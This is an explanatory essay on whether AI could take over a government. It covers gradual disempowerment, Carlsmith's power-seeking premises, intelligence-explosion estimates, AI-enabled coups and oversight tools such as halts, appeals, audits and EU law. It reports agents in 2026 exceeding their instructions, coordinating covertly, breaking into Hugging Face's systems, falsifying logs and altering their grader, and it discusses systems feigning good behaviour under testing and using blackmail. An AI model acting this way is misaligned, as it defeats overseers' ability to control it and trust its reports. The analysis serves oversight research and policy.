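Boudreaux says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that agenda control would be practically invisible, because people would not know about the options the AI had left out. The measures of coalitions can also miss it, because they change only if somebody counts the omitted options. For example, if rent support is not on the list, even all five officials together cannot choose it.

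In this example, each option loses to one of the others, so whoever decides what the committee votes on has power even without AI. Committee chairs and civil servants have always had some of this power. Officials can limit it by adding any other options they can think of.

Moon and Boudreaux also define an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, so no one outside it could ever change the outcome. This condition would also cover a human dictator and a jury that must be unanimous, since the jury's only minimal coalition is all 12 jurors. Identifying a loss of human control therefore also requires knowing who belongs to the coalition.

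Ministries are harder to describe in this way than committees, because many of their decisions involve no vote, only one official signing a file that others have prepared. A researcher would have to decide whether an official who approves each case in 36 seconds counts as a decision-maker. If every signature counted, the researcher would find that people still had all the power.

The model shows how people could lose control and what to look for, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* uses social choice theory for the opposite purpose, to work out how groups of people could jointly control AI systems.

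### Have states been through this before?

Ministers have long signed papers that they did not write and could not have written. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares AI with the secretariats of old empires. Officials there could take over the real decisions, while the ruler kept the throne, by controlling what was reported, where papers went and how orders were drafted. The paper predicts that AI systems will gain power as perfect bureaucrats rather than through a coup.

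*The Chancellor Trap* uses Robodebt as its modern example, arguing that the software shielded the Australian Cabinet from the effects of its policy until the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission. The dates don't fit this account well. Ministers could read about the harm in newspapers for years, and the government gave up the practice before the Royal Commission began. The paper is more convincing when it says that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner.

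Modern democracies have delegated much to bureaucracies and experts without losing control of them altogether. Parliaments question officials, auditors check their accounts, and courts overturn their decisions. Governments could oversee AI systems in the same ways. This is a good reason to doubt that delegation alone leads to government by machines.

But some of the control over bureaucracies comes from the bureaucrats themselves. They live under the laws they administer, and they can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Lawyers inside the Australian and Dutch governments gave early warnings, although their superiors acted far too late. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton" and avoid human checks and balances.

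A state with such a bureaucracy would have too much power over its citizens, as Dubarle feared in 1948. Bullock, Hammond and Krier write in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that advanced AI could give a state this power through surveillance and control. They also describe the opposite danger, that the state could lose legitimacy relative to private groups with powerful AI. In either case, people could lose control of government even if AI systems weren't governing.

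Critics have used this point against the idea of gradual disempowerment. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls it a useful way to look at other risks but not an important risk itself. It argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners gain power and somebody is still in charge. If they don't, the problem is misalignment, which means that AI systems pursue goals people didn't intend. The essay accepts that gradual disempowerment involving moderately misaligned systems that do not seek power is a distinct risk and might be plausible.

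Supporters reply that the choice between obedient and disobedient AI is too simple. Even if every ministry and company had software that did what its owner wanted and approved, competition could still push all the owners towards results that few people like. An owner who stopped alone would fall behind. This reply works only where competition is strong enough to leave owners no real choice, so it is more convincing about armies and companies than about passport offices.

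### Could AI help people keep control?

AI could also help citizens deal with the state. Someone whose claim was wrongly refused could use an AI assistant to find the relevant rule, draft an appeal and spot that thousands of other people had the same problem. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that agents could guide people through complex matters, detect manipulation and help them organise against governments or companies that overreach. It says this depends on democratic states supporting open and decentralised access to the best models.

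The essay *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* considers a world where everyone has a loyal AI representative. It concludes that representatives would help somewhat but not solve the problem, because states and companies pursue goals too. For the sake of argument, it assumes people have 60 per cent of the world's ability to pursue goals, and companies and states have 20 per cent each.

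If AI doubled everyone's ability, those shares would stay the same. But if it doubled people's ability and quadrupled that of companies and states, people's share would fall to about 43 per cent, so each person could do more than before and still lose influence. If it instead quadrupled people's ability and doubled that of companies and states, people's share would rise to 75 per cent. The outcome therefore depends on who gets the better AI and how much of it they can afford.

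An AI representative can write an excellent appeal, but a court has to hear it and the government has to obey the court. AI advisers could strengthen voters a good deal while those institutions work, but could do much less if the state no longer had any reason to respect them.

### Could people take the work back?

On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano gave a reason to doubt that people could take back control. He said that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no other options and the system could clearly stop them. He added that almost all the "people" (his quotation marks) doing anything in the world would oppose going back.

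In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might struggle to take power back from AI systems. The systems would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The first reason assumes that the systems already rule, so it cannot explain how they gained power. The other two can make it hard for a government to stop using AI much earlier, while officials still have every legal right to do so.

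An economic model that MIT describes suggests how people could lose the skills. When AI gives people very accurate answers, they have less reason to learn for themselves. But their learning also adds to the general knowledge everyone shares, which takes constant effort to sustain. In the model, fairly accurate AI can make people better off, but very accurate AI can make them worse off by eroding shared knowledge, possibly past a tipping point. A model cannot show where that point lies for a real tax office. A ministry can also pay people to keep learning when they have no immediate need to.

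*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their practical influence and any realistic way of restoring it. Dependence on AI is not enough. A ministry that relies on AI and would need five years to train new staff is in serious trouble, but its loss of control is not permanent if it can survive those five years and nobody can stop it from hiring.

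Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out people's resistance. In these accounts, feedback makes the problem worse but never slows it down, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, or to resist because they feel it takes away their freedom. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds, so their paths may diverge or reverse.

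His evidence comes from earlier technologies, and he acknowledges that the comparisons mainly illustrate patterns. But the public resisted Robodebt and the Dutch benefits rules, and governments eventually gave way. A model of gradual disempowerment that left out such resistance would have predicted the wrong outcome in both cases.

Resistance still has to come in time. Benefits officers can strike effectively only while the office needs them, and voters can demand the return of human officials only while elections still decide who governs. When delegation happens step by step, people may have years or decades to respond, so the speed of each decision matters much less than whether they notice the trend and agree to act on it.

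*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations between people and language models. It distinguishes disempowerment from deference, since a person can follow a model's advice without losing anything important. The harm comes when relying on the model distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to judgements that don't reflect their own values. The paper describes the process identified by Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what happens to one user. It also predicts that people will compete with teams that combine people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents.

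Conversations with a chatbot cannot show whether a state now needs its citizens less. The software company that He and colleagues studied, where human review fell behind, is a closer comparison, but it still needed its developers. No government has yet handed over enough of its work to AI to test whether it could take that work back.

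## Could AI systems take over a government against its will?

An AI takeover would happen against a government's will, unlike a gradual handover of work, in which the government agrees to each step. Anyone who thinks a takeover is possible therefore has to explain why a system would act against its owners and how it could win against a state that was trying to stop it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

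*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the argument into six premises about the world by 2070. Each one assumes the earlier ones are true.

1. People will be able to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what it takes to gain power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as military strategy or persuasion. The cost will be acceptable.
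2. People will have strong incentives to build and use these systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great harm, for example more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
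6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised it to over 10 per cent, and he calls the estimate highly unstable.

Taking over a single government requires less than this, because AI systems could seize one state while people still ran the others, and the loss need not be permanent. Someone with Carlsmith's views should therefore, if anything, give it a higher probability than his figure. But a state that lost control of its AI systems might get help from its neighbours, and humanity as a whole could not get such outside help.

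### Why would a system seek power?

Developers shape a system's behaviour by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, but they can only reward or penalise what they notice. In Carlsmith's example, a system that developers penalise for lying may learn either not to lie or only to avoid lies that people would detect, and it passes the same tests either way.

Power helps with almost any goal. A system meant to cut hospital waiting times could do more with a larger budget, and nothing if someone switched it off. It might therefore try to get money and avoid being switched off without valuing either for its own sake.

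A small example shows the mathematics behind this idea. A program stands at a fork where the left-hand path leads to one room and the right-hand path leads to three. If its designer picks one of the four rooms at random as its goal, the program will need to turn right three times out of four. Researchers have proved more general theorems of this kind. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much they support the fear of a takeover. The small example also assumes that goals are picked at random, which developers don't do, and that nobody tries to stop the program from turning right.

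Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has argued that people have no reason to give machines drives such as self-preservation, and that AI would not want to take control. The psychologist Steven Pinker attributes the human urge to dominate to natural selection, which AI systems have not gone through. Both points count against stories of machines that hate or envy people, but they don't answer Carlsmith's argument, which concerns systems that would seek power only as a means to other goals. A better objection to his argument is that a system might pursue goals only within its current task and have no long-term plans that power could serve.

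In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith counts something as an attempted takeover only if the system chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover, and sees a realistic chance of success. By that definition, a program that wrecks a payment system by accident isn't attempting a takeover. But a system that wanted power and expected to fail would have good reason to behave well, so years of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of its safety than its owners might hope. Such a system would also have to know when people were testing it, so *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists awareness of being in training or in use as a precondition of the argument.

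### Fast thought and many copies

None of the six premises is about speed, but speed could make the fourth and fifth more likely, most simply by letting AI systems think faster. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's point that nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. Signals in a computer can also travel about a million times as fast as those in a nerve.

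These figures compare the speed of components, not the speed of thinking. A language model needs billions of calculations for each word, so GPT-6 Astra writes only about ten times as fast as a person reads. An AI system plotting a takeover with that advantage could prepare more thoroughly than the officials opposing it, but it would not be so fast that they seemed motionless by comparison.

The ability to run many copies is a larger advantage. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many researchers AI could replace if it reached expert level while using as many tokens per task as it does today. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens that OpenAI's computers can produce in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model used, in one set of tests, on a research task with an eight-hour limit. The result is 20 million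 researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. Even the low end is roughly the size of the US federal government's civilian workforce.

Copies may also coordinate better than groups of people. In an OpenAI test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents were meant to work separately, but they found a way to communicate and acted together. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a state that discovered how to mislead or block one could probably do the same to the rest.

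### Can AI research speed itself up?

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would be the most dangerous kind of speed, because people would have less time between the first signs of trouble and the point when they could no longer stop the system. Chan and colleagues define it as AI progress so fast that advances that would otherwise take years take months or less. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

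Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. But Chan and colleagues note that AI systems still cheat on tasks and misreport their work.

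Suppose AI does all the research. Better software then produces more or better automated researchers, who improve the software further. At the same time, the easy ideas run out. The outcome depends on a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort:

*r > 1: progress speeds up; r = 1: it continues at the same rate; r < 1: it slows down*

Chan and colleagues use estimates by the researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With average values from that work, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The second therefore takes 3.4 months and the third takes 2.6. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

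The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range includes values below 1, which would mean progress slowed. The calculation also ignores shortages of data and of computers for experiments. Training a new model can take three months or more, and it is unclear how far companies could avoid that wait by improving models they already have.

Tasks that AI can't do are another obstacle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the share of research tasks that AI can perform and how much research it does with a given amount of computing. Increasing the amount of research per unit of computing eventually achieves little unless AI can also perform a larger share of the tasks. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, even infinitely fast AI cannot make the whole project more than ten times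 as fast.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculated that, for progress to keep accelerating this way, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

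The best available estimate is that each point makes engineers about 9 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, they would be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

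The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' work and accept that AI has not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that the gain per point is rising and do not rule out that it will soon be large enough.

Their threshold depends heavily on a quantity closely related to *r*, and they set that quantity at 1. If it were 1.4, close to the average that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold would fall to about 11 per cent. If it were 1.9, the threshold would be about 8 per cent, and the rough estimate of 9 per cent would already exceed it. The papers count research inputs differently, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the existing data cannot settle the question. AI companies have most of the missing figures, such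 as how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and automated research.

Faster AI research would not automatically produce a system able to run a country. Cunningham and colleagues expect abilities to accelerate first in areas where software can check its own answers, such as programming and mathematics. A system could become superhuman at both without being able to keep a political coalition together, though it might be very good at breaking into computers.

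### How much time would a warning leave?

Suppose that, at today's pace, AI able to threaten a government is five years away and the first serious warning comes from a weaker system after three years. Governments would have two years to react. If progress accelerated as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the same five years of progress would take about 18 months, and governments would have only about seven weeks after the warning. If *r* were below 1, they would have more than two years.

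More time would help only if people used it well. Carlsmith does not think a takeover requires rapid progress, and he gives several reasons people could fail to act on early warnings. They may fix the behaviour they saw and leave its cause in place. More capable systems may make fewer visible mistakes because they can better predict what people will notice. And some companies or states may carry on because they think the risk is small or the profit is worth it. He compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments have been discussing the problem since the late 1960s.

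He is more hopeful about what happens after a serious accident. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, and governments have largely prevented human cloning. A frightening failure by an AI system could likewise lead to recalls, new laws or even international bans, if the system had not already become too strong to stop.

### How quickly did people respond in 2026?

The first well-documented test of how quickly people respond came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives most of the dates.

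| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The break-in begins | 0 |
| 13 July | It ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the break-in to its own agents and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report | 46 |

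The break-in ended six days before OpenAI noticed anything, so its staff had no chance to stop it. But it lasted for parts of three days, long enough for people to step in if an alarm had reached them on the first day. Most of the delay was in detecting the problem, and once OpenAI noticed something was wrong, it found the source in about a day.

In another case, an OpenAI agent reportedly accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. If those dates are right, the company took at least 44 days to find out, which is long enough for even a slow agent to act before its supervisors can respond. The government heard 84 days after the event.

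People then stopped some of the work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, it said it would pause other training in which its most capable models used software tools. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The pauses delayed the company's work and may have reduced its revenue, but a ministry that relied on such agents to pay pensions would find it much harder to stop using them.

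None of these agents held governing power, and the published accounts do not describe any of them trying to gain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. The incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions and that their owners can be slow to find out, but they provide little evidence about whether agents could defeat a state that knew about them and was fighting back.

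### Laws, armies and consent

In March 1920, soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled. Workers went on a general strike, civil servants refused to carry out orders, and the central bank refused to pay out money. Kapp held the government's buildings but could not run the state, and he gave up after four days.

An AI system that took over a ministry's computers would also need people to cooperate. It could issue a thousand decrees a second, but police officers would have to enforce them and soldiers would have to not intervene. Its speed would help it far less against protesters in the street than in computer networks. Courts and parliaments could declare the decrees invalid, and officials could cut off the electricity or do the most urgent work on paper.

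In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument that separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products through society. That spread depends on how quickly people and organisations change, which often takes decades. Factories took about that long to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

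Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between ability and power. However capable a system is, it gains power over a hospital or an army only if people connect it and give it authority. They think organisations will first demand proof that a system works reliably in less important jobs, and that a system with badly distorted goals would fail long before anyone trusted it with a government. In their view, people who fear a takeover overlook this long series of tests.

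This is a strong objection to any scenario in which a new model rules a country within days. Chan and colleagues accept part of it, writing that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Politics can also obstruct AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 US data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

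LeCun thinks that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, so the systems in Carlsmith's first premise would need methods that don't yet exist. If LeCun is right, a takeover is further away than many people fear. But the systems Carlsmith describes need to outperform people only at some tasks that bring power.

Passing tests may also be less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where the chimpanzees design vaccines and election strategies in return for food. They do excellent work, so more people want to use them outside the laboratory. Their work shows that they are useful, but not how they would behave if they had a chance to take power. People under pressure may adopt AI systems without even a record of good work. The UAE set its ministries a two-year deadline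 for adopting AI agents, and the US military used language models in a war before anyone could test them in one.

Slow adoption also does not protect against a system that causes harm during testing. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems even though Hugging Face had not adopted them.

Carlsmith lists ways a system without an army or public consent might get human help, including payment, persuasion and blackmail. It might also gain influence peacefully by providing services that people wanted. But he stresses that seeking power is very different from getting it. A system would have to stay hidden, find money and computers, and compete with people who had their own AI tools. A takeover would be much more likely to succeed after gradual disempowerment, when the state had already automated its payments, police and weapons.

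### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

The plotters could also be human. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group might use advanced AI to seize a government, perhaps from inside it. Wiener feared something similar in 1950. Davidson and his co-authors add that AI could remove the obstacle that defeated Kapp, because a leader who could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI would no longer need their cooperation.

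AI systems could help people seize a government in at least three ways. A head of state or a company could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then install in the army or the ministries. Or a few people could have sole access to AI abilities that help with a coup, such as planning or hacking, while everyone else had weaker tools.

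Rapid AI research would make the third danger worse. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a company's three-month lead over its rivals would equal two and a half years of progress at the present pace. The company's managers might have a system that no court, parliament or competitor could match or even understand. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, warn that checks on power work only while nobody is vastly better than everyone else at thinking and carrying out plans.

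A coup of this kind needs fewer assumptions than a takeover by AI. The software does what its user wants, so it doesn't have to develop its own goals, and if its makers are the plotters, it doesn't have to deceive them. People have also seized governments many times, while no AI system has. Someone persuaded by LeCun's and Pinker's arguments about AI therefore still has reason to worry about a coup by the people who own AI systems.

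The plotters would still need robots and drones, which cannot yet replace a whole army. A president who wanted to automate an army would have to buy the equipment over several years, while suppliers, generals and legislators watched. A coup that relied on hacking or blackmail could start sooner, but it would leave most human soldiers and officials in place, and they could refuse orders as Kapp's did.

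If such a coup succeeded, people would still govern, but very few of them. These rulers would depend completely on the AI systems that had replaced their soldiers and officials. If those systems later stopped obeying, the rulers would have no soldiers or officials to fall back on.

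## What can keep fast systems under human authority?

An agency that cannot have people check each decision has at least five other options. It can limit in advance what its software may do, halt or delay the software automatically, reverse mistakes on appeal, audit a sample of decisions, or use AI to help people examine decisions. Establishing the supervision premise would require showing that all five fail even in combination, since one may catch errors that another misses.

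### Limits set in advance

An official who caps a program's payments at €2,000 each makes one decision that governs every later payment, however fast the program works. AI agents need more detailed limits because they choose their own steps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system would record what each agent does, because agents being tested at OpenAI in July 2026 falsified their own activity logs.

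Many organisations seem far from having this kind of control over their AI agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents in use, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. The researchers treat the figures as rough because a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey.

Narrow permissions make an agent less useful, because it has to stop and ask more often. A ministry with 5,000 agents and one-year expiry dates would also have to consider about 20 renewals every working day, and the official responsible might start approving them without reading them.

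Limits also fail when permitted actions cause harm. An agent allowed to read medical files and send letters could reveal a diagnosis to the wrong person without exceeding either permission. Software does harm, too, when it correctly applies a wrong rule, as in Robodebt.

### Halts and delays

Automatic halts have contained much of the harm from fast trading, and a government agency could install similar halts. Suppose its software decides 10,000 claims a day and normally refuses 1,200. If refusals vary only by chance, a rule that halts the software above 1,300 refusals a day would cause a false alarm about once in four years. If a fault made the software refuse everyone, the rule would halt it on the first day. But a fault that wrongly refused 20 extra people a day would, on average, continue for about half a year before triggering the halt, and nearly 3,000 people would have been wrongly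 refused by then.

Halts are harder to design for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an emergency stop needs a trigger specified in advance, and that people often can't specify one when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Returning a system to an earlier state also requires that state to be safe. For pensions it is fairly safe, since a ministry could repeat last month's payments while staff look for the fault. But once an agent has sent confidential files to a stranger, returning to an earlier state can't undo the disclosure.

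A compulsory delay gives people time to check a decision even when no alarm sounds. An agency can limit the disruption by delaying only harmful decisions, so that new benefits start at once but cuts wait 30 days. A delay works badly when waiting is dangerous, as when a child needs protection, and it achieves nothing if nobody uses the time to check.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose halts for AI developers. An independent supervisor could stop a company from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Each company would also publish in advance the checks it must finish before its next major step. They acknowledge that these rules still require judgement. An exchange can measure a 7 per cent fall in prices exactly, but people have to decide whether a company has adequately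 investigated a worrying test result.

### Reversal on appeal

Appeals save work because staff re-examine only the cases that someone disputes. The person affected may also know facts that the file lacks. But people can appeal effectively only if they know why the decision went against them, and a successful appeal helps only if it comes before the harm is permanent.

US constitutional law addresses both problems through "due process", the requirement that government follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required officials to hold a hearing before ending a person's welfare payments, and required the decision-maker to give reasons and identify the evidence. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. Courts now weigh the person's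 interest, the risk of error, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government.

The majority in *Mathews* noted that someone who won the later hearing would receive full back payment. Justice William Brennan, who dissented, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after his benefits stopped.

AI could help agencies meet their duty to give reasons. Caputo (2026), a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, complains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that many people get no explanation beyond a form letter citing obscure rules. A language model could cheaply tell each claimant which evidence fell short and what would strengthen an appeal. But it might write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the decision. Caputo would have agencies check that the cited evidence exists and that the system treats similar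 cases as its explanation implies. If a letter gives the claimant's income as the reason for a denial, staff could run the case again with a lower income and see whether the answer changes. They couldn't run this test on a human official, who would remember the case.

A successful appeal can also help more people when software makes the decisions. Caputo argues that when a court overrules one of thousands of officials, the rest may carry on as before, whereas correcting an algorithm changes every later decision. As Robodebt showed, this works only if some court or official has the power to order a change to the whole system.

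Past decisions are harder to correct, and even an agency with a good appeals process can make more mistakes than it can quickly reverse. If a court cancelled a million decisions and each took half an hour to redo, the work would occupy 250 officials for about a year. Caputo suggests that courts may often do better to leave the decisions in force while the agency fixes the fault, though not when the system has systematically refused benefits to people who were entitled to them.

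### What 300 correct files prove

An audit can find errors that nobody appeals against. Suppose software makes a million decisions, and auditors pick 300 at random and find no mistakes. The true error rate could still be about 1 per cent. If it were exactly that, each file would have a 99 per cent chance of being correct, and the chance that all 300 were correct would be:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

If 10,000 of the million decisions were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. Auditors who find no errors in 300 files can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of files checked gives this limit approximately.

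| Files checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Possible errors in a million decisions | Work at six minutes a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 300 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 3,000 hours |

Checking all one million files would take 100,000 hours. The sample size auditors need for a given level of confidence hardly depends on the total number of decisions, so 300 files are about as informative for ten million decisions as for one million. Unlike individual review, sampling can therefore keep up with a growing volume of decisions.

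Random sampling is much worse at finding rare errors than common ones. If the software wrongly recorded 50 people in a million as dead, a sample of 300 would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of including any of them. An audit that simply counted mistakes would also give a false death record, which might stop a person's pension, the same weight as a payment that was one euro short. Auditors can therefore check the most serious decisions more often. If the system recorded 2,000 deaths a month, staff could check them all in 200 hours.

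But auditors have to know which cases to check. Suppose that, out of a million people, the software mishandles all 5,000 who have two part-time jobs. A random sample of 300 has about a 22 per cent chance of including none of them, and if it includes one, the mistake may look like an isolated error. If auditors suspected the problem, they could quickly confirm it by checking 30 files from that group.

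Even when auditors check a large sample of decisions, they can miss errors that someone has deliberately hidden. A corrupt official might set procurement software to favour one company, then make sure that each file contained a convincing reason for choosing it. Auditors could read every file and find nothing wrong. Software might also interfere with the audit, since the agents tested at OpenAI altered the program that graded them. Auditors therefore need evidence that neither the official nor the software can change, such as bank records or logs that someone else keeps.

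A good result also goes out of date when the agency changes its software. Caputo would require agencies to log every change. They would also have to give notice and explain the likely effects when an update significantly alters the results, the factors behind them or their impact on different groups. Agencies could decide beforehand what counts as significant, such as a certain change in the share of disability claims the system approves.

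### Could AI make the state easier to scrutinise?

Caputo mainly argues that AI could help people understand government better than they do now. He describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but courts, legislators and the public find the experts' decisions hard to follow. Since 1887, when Congress created a commission to regulate the railways, US law has responded largely by requiring records, reasons and procedures. Judges who cannot assess the science can at least check whether an agency followed the required procedures.

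Those steps have accumulated. According to Caputo, a recent revision of one air-quality limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. It would therefore be unfair to compare AI with an idealized human government that everyone can understand.

Earlier technologies helped agencies do more, but scarce human experts still had to make sense of the results. Caputo thinks AI could also make the results easier to understand. A legislator's assistant could ask an AI system which assumptions support a cost estimate and how the answer would change under others. People can check only a sample of benefits decisions, but another AI system could examine all of them and pass suspicious cases to officials. Caputo expects this to work best for decisions that apply fairly clear rules to many cases. He would leave people to choose between competing values, such as drug safety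 and patients' access to new drugs.

His legal proposal is a "Model and System Dossier", which would record each system's purpose, data, tests, monitoring, changes and responsible officials. If independent auditors confirmed that an agency had met set standards, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. People could still challenge a decision by showing a specific flaw. US agencies' latest inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. A central office that reviewed each high-impact use once a year would handle about nine a week, regardless of how many decisions the systems made.

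Caputo says his proposal works only if the resources needed for checking grow more slowly than the complexity of what the auditors check. If both grow at the same rate, the dossier will become another layer of paperwork. He argues that checking an answer generally takes fewer resources than producing it and that auditors can reuse tests, but he doesn't offer data from a working agency on the resources checking requires.

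Supervisors would also come to depend on machines. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, worry that people will come to see algorithms as the only possible check on other algorithms, leaving less and less room for human judgement. They want people to lead audits and to set and record the goals of every agent.

This dependence matters most if both systems make the same mistakes. Suppose the first system makes 10,000 errors in a million decisions and the checking system catches 90 per cent of them, leaving 1,000. If half of the errors are of a kind that neither system can detect, the checker misses all 5,000 of those and 10 per cent of the rest, leaving 5,500. An agency can reduce this risk by buying the checker from a different developer, though different models may have learned from much of the same data. The agency also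 needs a contract that lets outsiders test both systems. Caputo warns that vendors may resist audits by claiming trade secrets, or make it expensive to switch to a competitor.

People can audit the checker by sampling the decisions it passed, or by planting known errors and counting how many it catches. Planted errors would also improve one of Caputo's tests for human reviewers, which is to watch for officials who never overrule the software. A low override rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful official will seldom overrule software that is nearly always right. Missing ten planted errors in a row, however, would show that an official isn't checking.

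### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a government can automate decisions if its parliament passes such a law. Where an agency or company relies on consent or a contract, people have at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

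In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could have lost their protection because the company that understood the score had not formally made the decision. By the same reasoning, an agency whose officials nearly always follow a risk score might not avoid Article 22 by having one of them sign each decision.

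*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they are in use. These include many systems for public benefits, policing and migration. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it in a safe state. The article doesn't require a person to check every decision.

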